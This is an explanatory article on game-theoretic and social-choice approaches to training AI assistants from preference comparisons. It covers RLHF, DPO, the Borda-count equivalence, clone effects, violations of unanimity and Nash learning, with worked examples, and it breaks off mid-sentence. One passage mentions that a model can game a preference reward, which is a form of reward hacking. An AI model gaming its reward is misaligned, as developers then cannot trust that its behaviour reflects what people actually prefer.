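# Game-theoretic and social-welfare approaches to training AI assistants

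## How assistants learn from preferences, and the ideas of game and welfare

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. At this stage it makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name but then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers train the model a second time so that it answers the question and stops. Part of this second training uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

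Game-theoretic and social-welfare approaches are proposals to change how training uses those judgements. Game theory studies choices whose outcome depends on what other players choose. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn many conflicting preferences into one decision. Both are relevant to assistants because a single assistant serves many people who do not all want the same answer.

The usual method, standard preference optimisation, fits one reward to everybody's comparisons and then optimises the model for that reward. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 2011, when two groups independently proposed that a learning program could infer its goal from comparisons between behaviours, without a numerical reward from its designers.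 Researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games before text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later applied it to the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still present the same three stages (imitation, reward, optimisation) as the standard pipeline.

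### From a comparison to a policy

A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before preference training, usually after it has learned to imitate good example answers. For InstructGPT, these examples covered about 13,000 prompts.

To collect preferences, developers have the model produce two answers to a prompt $x$ and ask a person to mark the better one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers at once, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The result is a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write a good answer or explain what makes one good, since people find it far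 easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

The list then has to become a score. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has one, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

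Equal scores mean a coin toss. With a lead of 1 the better answer wins about 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3 about 95%. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to find the scores that would have made the recorded choices most likely, which comes to the same thing as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

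The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the preferred one, and close to zero when it scores the preferred answer much higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss the same, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

Last comes the policy. The model answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, none with human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that score well. The objective is:

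$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with the weight $\beta$ setting the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate on text that resembles what it has already scored; it also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. If the optimisation succeeds completely, the best policy has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales so that the total is one:

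$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves this formula for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, an answer's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. The constant cancels when this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the policy can be trained on the comparisons in a single stage. This method (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

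RLHF and DPO make the same assumption about preferences, and the difference between them hardly matters for most of the arguments about games and welfare.

Early results explain why the recipe spread. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and when the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Developers have since added other kinds of training. Lambert divides today's post-training into imitation, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In his account, preference training shapes style and handles subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) publish a recipe from Amazon in which RLHF is the last of eight stages. They put it last because they expect a model to game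 a preference reward more easily than a test that code either passes or fails. RLHF still produced a gain that the earlier stages had not, raising the model's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

The comparisons no longer need to come from people. Amazon's team commissioned no new human annotation, and Lambert reports that many new projects use judgements by other AI models because human data is so expensive. Using AI judgements doesn't change how many comparisons are turned into one reward.

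### Pooling is also a decision

The Bradley–Terry loss does not record who made each comparison. Suppose 73% of the comparisons on some pair favour the first answer. Everyone may be unsure but lean towards the first answer, or 73% of people may be certain that the first is better and the other 27% just as certain that the second is. The fitted reward gap is 1 in both cases.

Treating disagreement as noise around a shared standard is right if the disagreement is mostly slips of attention, and some of it surely is. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model trained on the choices of four-fifths of them predicted those of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices it had trained on, so their preferences were evidently similar. But OpenAI had picked the contractors with a screening test, over 96% of the prompts were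 in English, and the contractors were guessing what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and they claim nothing broader.

When people disagree because they want different things, fitting a single reward settles the disagreement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that reward modelling is then preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation, and that a formula nobody chose for the purpose fixes the trade-offs between people. They add that, in an idealised setting, this formula ranks answers exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, does. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the same point about machine learning in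 general, that a loss function over many people's data acts as an implicit rule for combining them.

The value of $\beta$ can determine how strongly the trained policy favors the majority's answer. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference policy gives equally often, and 55% of people prefer the first. The fitted reward gap is about 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the first answer 55% of the time, matching the split in the population. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, and the 45% who prefer the other answer practically never see it. People's preferences are the same in all three cases, and the only change is to a setting that an engineer probably chose with training stability in mind.

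It might be right to give nearly everyone the majority's answer, to alternate between the two answers, or to find a third that nobody minds. Discussing which is right requires some vocabulary.

### Votes, welfare and games

The *win rate* of one answer over another is the share of the population that prefers the first on a given prompt. If 55 of 100 users prefer a short reply to a long one, the short reply has a win rate of 55%.

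*Utility* is a number that measures how good an answer is for one person, including how strongly they care about it. The correct dose of a medicine might have a utility of 10 for a patient about to take it and 1 for someone who is just curious.

A *ranking* is only the order in which a person puts the answers, while an *intensity* is how much better one answer is than another for that person. Someone who finds a reply slightly smoother and someone whom the alternative would have put in hospital tick the same box. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this as the drawback of pairwise comparison, which "may hide intensity of preference". Developers could keep more of it than they usually do. Many ask people to mark their preference on a scale, from "much better" through "about the same" to "much worse", and then, as Lambert reports, reduce the mark to a plain winner and loser before training.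 Meta's Llama 2 did use the strength of preference, as a margin by which the preferred answer's score had to lead. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much at that scale. That is evidence about how well the reward model performed and says little about whose interests the lost information would have protected. (Theorists measure the possible cost by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average that a method delivers.)

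A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns the utilities of several parties into one number to be maximised. Halpern and colleagues give an example with two answers. The first is worth 2 to everybody; the second is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Utilitarian welfare, the average utility, is 2 for both, so it ranks them equally. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is 4 for the first and 3 for the second (counting one person from each half), so it favours the first. Maximin welfare, the utility of the worst-off party, also favours the first, by 2 to 1. The three rules use the same utilities but differ in how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

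Win rates alone are enough to check for a *Condorcet winner*, an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer. If users prefer a plain summary to a chatty one by 60 to 40 and to a technical one by 52 to 48, the plain summary is the Condorcet winner, because the size of each majority doesn't matter. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose one user ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three users prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a *preference cycle*, and it can arise even when each user's ranking is consistent. No single list of scores can reproduce it, since X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

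In game theory, a *zero-sum game* is one in which one player gains exactly what the other loses, like a bet between two friends. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, if everyone drives on the left, no driver does better by switching to the right alone. Choosing answers becomes a zero-sum game if two players each propose an answer to the same prompt and the population votes between them. If 60% prefer the first player's answer, that player gains 20 points, the margin of the vote, and the other loses 20. With the cyclic answers X, Y and Z, a player who always proposes the same one will lose to an opponent who has noticed. The equilibrium is for both players to propose each answer a third of the time, as in rock–paper–scissors. Nash welfare and Nash equilibrium are both named after the mathematician John Nash but are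 otherwise unrelated in what follows.

### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a runner writes to an assistant: "I twisted my ankle yesterday. Can I race on Saturday?" Answer A is a one-line verdict. Answer B gives the verdict with a paragraph of reasons. Answer C runs to two pages and goes through every injury it could be. The users who might send such a prompt fall into three groups, with invented shares:

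| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 5% | C | B | A |

Adding up the groups gives the win rates. Only the first group ranks A above B or C, so A beats each of them with 55%. B beats C with 95%, because only the last group ranks C above B. The majorities contain no cycle.

A is the first choice of more than half the users and the last choice of all the others, while B is nobody's last choice. Two users drawn at random agree on how to rank B and C roughly nine times in ten, but agree on how to rank A and B only about half the time.

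The table shows how people rank the answers but not how strongly they prefer one to another. The 55% may find the one-line verdict slightly more convenient, while the 40% find it useless. Or the 55% may be people who will not read a paragraph on a phone and would get nothing from one, while the 40% merely like having reasons. Both populations produce the same table and, if everyone picks the answer they rank higher, the same comparisons.

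Researchers have taken four positions on how to handle preferences like these. Some would keep a single reward because they think one score fitted to good data serves most people well enough. Others would train the policy towards the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player proposes an answer and the preferred answer wins. A third group would estimate what answers are worth to different people, openly choose a social welfare function, and train the policy to maximise it. A fourth would model the conversation itself as a game between the user and the assistant, in which each turn is a move.

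## The case for a single reward, and the voting rule inside it

Keeping a single reward is the oldest of these positions. One good reason developers have stuck with it is that a reward model can score answers nobody has compared, which let OpenAI train InstructGPT on prompts without human labels. An ordinary voting rule counts ballots, so it can't rank a candidate who wasn't on them. Halpern and colleagues point out that feedback on an assistant has to carry over to new answers, new prompts and new people. A reward model covers the first two by design because it can score any answer to any prompt, though how well it does so is an empirical question. The evidence is thinner for new people. OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it hadn't been trained on, but they had passed the same screening test as the contractors who supplied its training data.

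The fit is also stable. If every answer has its own free score, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that there is then exactly one best set of scores, up to an added constant, provided each answer beats every other at least once in the data. A small penalty on large scores makes that condition unnecessary. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because the loss isn't convex in their weights, but the training target stays fixed, whereas training towards an equilibrium usually means playing against opponents that change as the policy does.

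The method also requires very little from the people who give feedback. Each person can make a single comparison anonymously, whereas a method that models different groups needs some way of telling which judgements belong together. If people share a standard, the fitted scores will reflect it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, observe that when the data come from one person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores converge on that person's own as comparisons accumulate. The same is true of a group with identical tastes. Halpern and colleagues, critics of the method, grant that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Many requests are like that. For example, hardly anyone wants code that crashes.

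People disagree about other requests, but the fitted reward model still gives each answer a single score, which has a precise meaning.

### The Borda count inside the fit

In an election by Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below. The Borda score of an answer is the same idea expressed as a probability. It is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to one drawn at random from the comparison pool, with a draw against itself counting as half a win. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the win rate of $y$ over $z$ and $D$ for the distribution of answers in the pool:

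$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The theorem is that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. "Unrestricted" means that there is one prompt, that the comparisons are so many that their frequencies equal the true win rates, and that each answer can take any score regardless of the others. The proof Halpern and colleagues give takes a few lines. Under these conditions the loss is

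$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

Differentiate it with respect to the score of one answer $y$. That score appears in the comparisons $y$ wins and in those it loses, and the two sets of terms combine into

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every answer in the pool, so

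$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

In words, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. This function is strictly increasing, and by the last equation, $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$ for every answer $y$. So one answer has a higher score $r$ than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

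The key equation is nearly a century old. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments and also find it in Bradley and Terry's paper. Both works assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the result for RLHF, where that assumption usually fails because of "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or whether the instructions were to reward helpfulness or to avoid harm.

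The runner with the twisted ankle shows the theorem at work. If the one-line verdict (A), the verdict with reasons (B) and the two-page survey (C) are equally common in the pool, their Borda scores are about 0.53, 0.63 and 0.33. The fitted rewards, with C set to zero, are about 0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C. So B wins, although 55% of users prefer A to it. These rewards give the following predictions:

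| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

Every prediction is wrong by 16 points, but each answer's two predicted win rates add up to the same total as its two actual ones. The totals are 110% for A (39% plus 71% predicted), 140% for B and 50% for C. With only one score per answer, the fit cannot match all three pairs, so it matches each answer's average win rate.

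The trained policy reflects this ranking, since training raises B's probability by a larger factor than A's. B may still not become the most common answer if the reference policy almost never gives it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF with no KL constraint picks the Borda winner, and that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting.

A developer who had deliberately chosen the Borda count could defend B as the result. Nobody ranks B last, while 45% of users rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which is a respectable aim for a product that gives one answer to strangers. The classic complaint is that Borda rewards blandness, because an answer that some people love and others hate loses to one that everybody finds all right.

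The Borda count's tendency to favour broadly acceptable options also protects minorities less than one might hope. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps with college admissions and whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. This is slightly convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money. With only two options, no compromise is available, so the majority's choice gets the higher Borda score.

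Even in the ankle example, the compromise, B, wins only because the pool contains enough of C, the two-page answer that hardly anyone wants. B beats C by much more than A does, so B's Borda score exceeds A's only when C makes up more than a ninth of the pool. Changing C's share can therefore reverse the ranking of A and B without anyone changing their mind about either.

### What majority labels change

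Many developers have several people judge the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the dissenting votes as noise. This changes the voting rule, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

After the cleaning, every win rate is either 100% or 0%. The theorem still applies, now to the cleaned data, and an answer's average win rate becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by a majority. Ranking candidates by the number of majority contests they win is Copeland's rule. In the ankle example A beats both rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now comes first. The same people with the same opinions have produced a different assistant. (A technical wrinkle is that A never loses in the cleaned data, so the loss keeps falling as A's score grows without limit. The small penalty on large scores fixes this.)

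Unlike the Borda count, Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first when there is one. But it treats B's 95% victory over C and A's 55% victory over B as equal. Whether to use the cleaning step or keep the split votes depends on whether one thinks the majority should get its way or that nearly half the users should also count. If only one person judges each pair, there is no majority to take, and the disagreement stays in the data as conflicting labels from different people.

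### Near-copies of an answer

A language model asked for many answers to one prompt tends to repeat the same few in different words. Suppose the pool for the ankle question holds eight paraphrases of A, the one-line verdict, and one copy each of B and C. C is now a tenth of the pool, below the threshold of a ninth, so A overtakes B. The fitted rewards become about 0.38 for A and 0.36 for B. A's lead over C also shrinks by more than half, from 0.89, even though no user's preferences have changed.

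Procaccia and colleagues show that the standard fit has this weakness in general. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the rewards of the others. The standard fit is not robust in this sense, which matters most for data whose balance nobody controls, such as prompts that crowdworkers make up and answers sampled from a model. This weakness also lets anyone who can add answers to the pool influence the result.

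To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues weight answers by how unusual they are. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the chance that it is the nearest one in the pool to a random location in that space, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Eight paraphrases of one verdict then share roughly the weight that the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided people's preferences vary smoothly across the space. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models standing in for the annotators, adding clones changed the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one.

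This is a good repair, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar, and the comparisons can't determine that. In the ankle example, the weights now determine the winner, as the pool did before. B wins if C has more than a ninth of the total weight, and A wins if C has less. A similarity measure that places long answers far apart would favour B, while one that treats them all as much alike could favour A. Using an equilibrium between answers doesn't avoid the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates leave the equilibrium unchanged, but near-duplicates can shift it no matter how close they are.

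### When everybody agrees and the reward does not

Like every standard voting rule, an unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If everybody prefers answer A to answer B, then A beats any third answer at least as often as B does, so A has the higher Borda score.

Real reward models are not unrestricted. They compute scores from shared parameters, so raising the score of one answer moves others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest such case. Each answer is a fixed list of numbers (its features), the reward is a weighted sum of them, and training adjusts only the weights. They prove that for any convex loss of the usual kind, including Bradley–Terry, there are answers and voters for which the best-fitting reward ranks a unanimously preferred answer below its rival. The same fits can also contradict a consistent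 set of majority preferences, even when some linear reward would satisfy all of them. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof and report that correcting it leaves the theorem standing.)

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with only one voter. Three answers are described by two features, with $a$ at $(1, 0)$, $b$ at $(0, 0)$ and $c$ at $(-0.01,\, 0.01)$. The voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1, and therefore ranks $a$ first, $c$ second and $b$ last. A linear reward is then fitted to these comparisons, with the constraint that its two squared weights add up to one. Two of the three comparisons involve $a$, which is far from the others along the first feature, so putting nearly all the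 weight on that feature reduces the loss most. The answers $b$ and $c$ are so close together that ranking them correctly barely reduces the loss. The best fit therefore puts almost no weight on the second feature and ranks $c$ below $b$, the opposite of the voter's preference.

Ordinary training has no such explicit cap on the weights, but disagreement between voters also limits them. If some voters prefer $a$ to $b$ and others prefer $b$ to $a$, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, because it gives some voters' choices a probability near zero. Disputed pairs therefore keep the weights small, and the fit puts its limited weight on the directions where most of the comparisons, or the longest ones, lie. A pair on which all voters agree can fall in a direction that hardly affects the total.

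The failure can persist even when the reward is more flexible than a linear one. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deep networks and transformers. However, they construct a different data set to defeat each level of flexibility, and the number of answers has to grow with the flexibility (8 answers for polynomials of degree 2, 112 for degree 10). In these data sets, two blocs of voters disagree about every pair but one. Nobody has shown that a reward model with billions of parameters encounters anything like this in practice. Real reward models also often adjust the features during training, whereas the linear analysis holds them fixed.

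Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward fitted to real votes reverses the majority's preference. Their data come from elections in the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, in which five people ranked four machine-written statements. Across samples of 500 elections, with each statement reduced to 768 numbers, a linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, also linear, penalises such reversals directly and reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%. A linear reward could therefore have respected nearly all of these preferences, but fitting with the usual loss didn't produce one. However, these figures count reversals among the pairs used for fitting, so they don't show which reward would do better on a new question. Unanimity among five people is also much weaker than unanimity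 across a population, which hardly ever occurs.

Hollender and Kraiczy think the test matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Failing it then means that an answer can earn a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic, which no developer would defend as a compromise between the principles.

Their remedy keeps the standard loss and changes the data. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and are all scaled to the same length, the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs outside the data (as long as the voters are not all identical). Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. Rescaling is easy, but covering a space of hundreds of dimensions evenly may require many new comparisons. Switching to majority labels would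 not help, because Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that depends only on the majority's verdicts and must output a linear reward sometimes violates unanimity. They propose a rule that respects unanimity by filling the ranking from the top in Copeland's order and skipping any answer that no linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This guarantee assumes that each voter's ranking is itself linear in the features.

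### Losing variety

The remaining objection is about the policy and would apply even if the reward were perfect. With the ankle rewards, a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, and a KL weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives B 52% of the time, A 34% and C 14%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives B 99% of the time, and A, the one-line verdict that 55% of users like best, appears about once in eighty replies.

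Researchers call this preference collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats it as the extreme case of a bias that comes from the KL penalty itself, and the formula for the best policy makes the reason plain. The ratio between two answers' probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

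Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\exp(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$ is the odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. The trained policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are these preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$ (the tenth power at $\beta = 0.1$), multiplied by the reference policy's odds.

The reply is preference matching, which chooses the regulariser so that the policy reproduces the preference odds unchanged. In the simplest case, a reward for randomness (entropy) replaces the KL penalty. Maximising the average reward plus the policy's entropy, with equal weight, gives $\pi(y) \propto \exp(r(y))$, which removes both distortions. This keeps the single reward and changes only the policy derived from it. Halpern and colleagues also mention a less drastic option, which is to keep the usual objective and optimise it less aggressively.

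A policy that matches a fitted reward reproduces the reward's errors. In the ankle example, the fitted odds were wrong, so matching them gives the 52%, 34% and 14% above, and B appears more often than A even though most people prefer A. Matching is also not always desirable. If a fifth of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine to one with the right dose, a policy that matches them will recommend the wrong dose a fifth of the time. Even when every answer is legitimate, the policy draws its answer without knowing who is asking. More than half of the 14% of runners who would receive the two-page survey rank it last.

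## The case for training towards an equilibrium between answers

Unlike all the repairs described so far, Nash learning does not give each answer its own score. Its advocates think that the trouble begins when training turns "most people prefer this answer to that one" into a separate number for each answer, and that developers can skip this step and train a policy on the comparisons.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes training in two stages. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates how often the first answer would be preferred to the second. They can start with a language model prompted to pick the better answer, then correct it with human comparisons. In the second stage, two policies answer the same prompts and the preference model compares their answers. Training aims for the policy that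 no other policy beats on average.

### The game and its players

Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from policy $\pi$ to one drawn from policy $\pi'$. The objective is

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For each policy $\pi$, the inner part finds the rival that does best against it. The outer part picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. That worst result cannot exceed 50%, because a rival can always copy $\pi$ and tie. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some policy reaches 50%. If both players use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

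Both players in the game are policies, usually the current model and either a copy of it, an earlier version or a blend of the two. Neither represents a user or a group of users. People's preferences enter the game only through the win rates, which pool everyone's preferences just as the standard method does. The policies compete for the approval of the same pool of people, so an equilibrium is stable against rival models but is not an agreement among those people.

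### The maximal lottery

Social choice theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn in the 1980s, and note that others have since rediscovered it under different names.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that Nash learning without a KL penalty produces exactly this distribution. The margin of $y$ over $y'$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$, or $2P(y \succ y') - 1$ if nobody is indifferent. A maximal lottery is a distribution whose average margin against every rival is at least zero, which is the same as a win rate of at least 50%. The policies that solve the max-min problem are the ones that meet this condition. The result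 still holds when some people are indifferent, as long as they pick either answer with equal chance, which developers can encourage by shuffling the order in which they show the two answers.

For the runner with the twisted ankle, the maximal lottery always gives A, the one-line verdict. A wins 55% of comparisons with B, the verdict with reasons, and 55% with C, the two-page survey, so any policy that sometimes gives B or C loses to one that always gives A. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always gives it. With the same preferences, the standard fit chose B, at least when the three answers were equally common in the pool.

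### A cycle worked through

Now suppose that a different set of users sends the runner's question, with these rankings:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 25% | B | C | A |
| 30% | C | A | B |
| 15% | B | A | C |

The majorities form a cycle. A beats B with 60%, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 55%. The equilibrium has to mix the answers, as in rock–paper–scissors, but in unequal proportions.

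To find the equilibrium, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three answers. The margins are 20 points for A over B, 40 for B over C and 10 for C over A. If the mixture contains all three answers, each must tie with it, since otherwise a player could gain by giving the best of them more often. For A to tie, its gain against B must cancel its loss against C, so $20b = 10c$. For B to tie, $40c = 20a$. So $c$ is twice $b$ and $a$ is twice $c$, and the equilibrium gives A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. The check is simple:

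| Answer | Against A (4/7) | Against B (1/7) | Against C (2/7) | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

No answer beats the mixture. No other mixture does either, because its win rate is an average of the numbers in the last column.

The Borda count ranks B first, although B is the rarest answer in the equilibrium. B's win rate, averaged over its two rivals, is 0.55, compared with 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. A reward fitted to data in which the three answers are equally common therefore also ranks B first. A policy that optimises hard for that reward gives B nearly every time, even though 60% of users prefer A to B.

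Each answer's weight depends on the margin between the other two, so an answer can, oddly, lose weight by becoming more popular. Suppose B improves and now beats C with 80% of users. The equilibrium becomes 6/9 A, 1/9 B and 2/9 C, so B's share falls from 14% to 11%. This happens because C is the only answer that beats A. B's improvement makes C riskier to play, which makes A safer, and A beats B. The result follows from competition between policies, but it would be hard to explain to the users who changed their minds in B's favour.

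### What the equilibrium leaves out of account

The best argument for Nash learning may be that its result doesn't depend on the mix of answers in the comparison pool. In the original ankle example, the Borda winner changed from A to B when C's share of the pool rose above a ninth. The maximal lottery doesn't depend on how common C is, because it uses each pair's win rate separately. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model fails to fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward changes with the policy that generated the answers. An ideal preference model doesn't depend on that policy. They expect this to matter when developers train in rounds, since answers from the updated model would make the old reward out of date, while developers could simply add the new comparisons to a preference model. With limited data, the preference model will also be less accurate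 on pairs it has rarely seen, so Nash learning reduces the dependence on the pool but doesn't eliminate it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference on a toy problem. They asked a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Two of five simulated people ranked red first, green second and blue third; the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. RLHF made the model answer red nearly every time, while an equilibrium algorithm made it answer blue, the majority's favourite. When they removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue and the equilibrium algorithm still produced blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, RLHF settled arbitrarily on green, while the equilibrium algorithm gave each colour about a third of the time. The experiment used one prompt with three one-word answers, so it is weak evidence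 about real assistants, but it does confirm that both kinds of training reach the outcomes expected in theory.

Nash learning can also produce a model whose answers change less when the population changes slightly. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people whose preferences combine into an evenly balanced cycle. If the first type makes up one percentage point less than a third of the population, a model trained to maximise reward gives only the first answer. If it makes up one point more than a third, the model gives only the second. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each answer with a probability within about one percentage point of a third.

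In another of their examples, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and the two aims still differ. Three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and some constraint forces the policy to give the first twice as often as the second. (A strong KL penalty can have roughly this effect.) Giving the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third earns an average score of 0.73, which beats the 0.69 from always giving the third. But people prefer the third answer to an answer drawn from that mixture 50 times in 99, because the second answer's high score raises the mixture's average more than its chance of being preferred. Whether this favours Nash learning depends on whether a large gap in scores means that people care a lot. If it does, the mixture may well be the better policy.

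### Adding the penalty

A preference model makes mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them much as it exploits a faulty reward. Munos and colleagues therefore charge both players for moving away from the reference policy:

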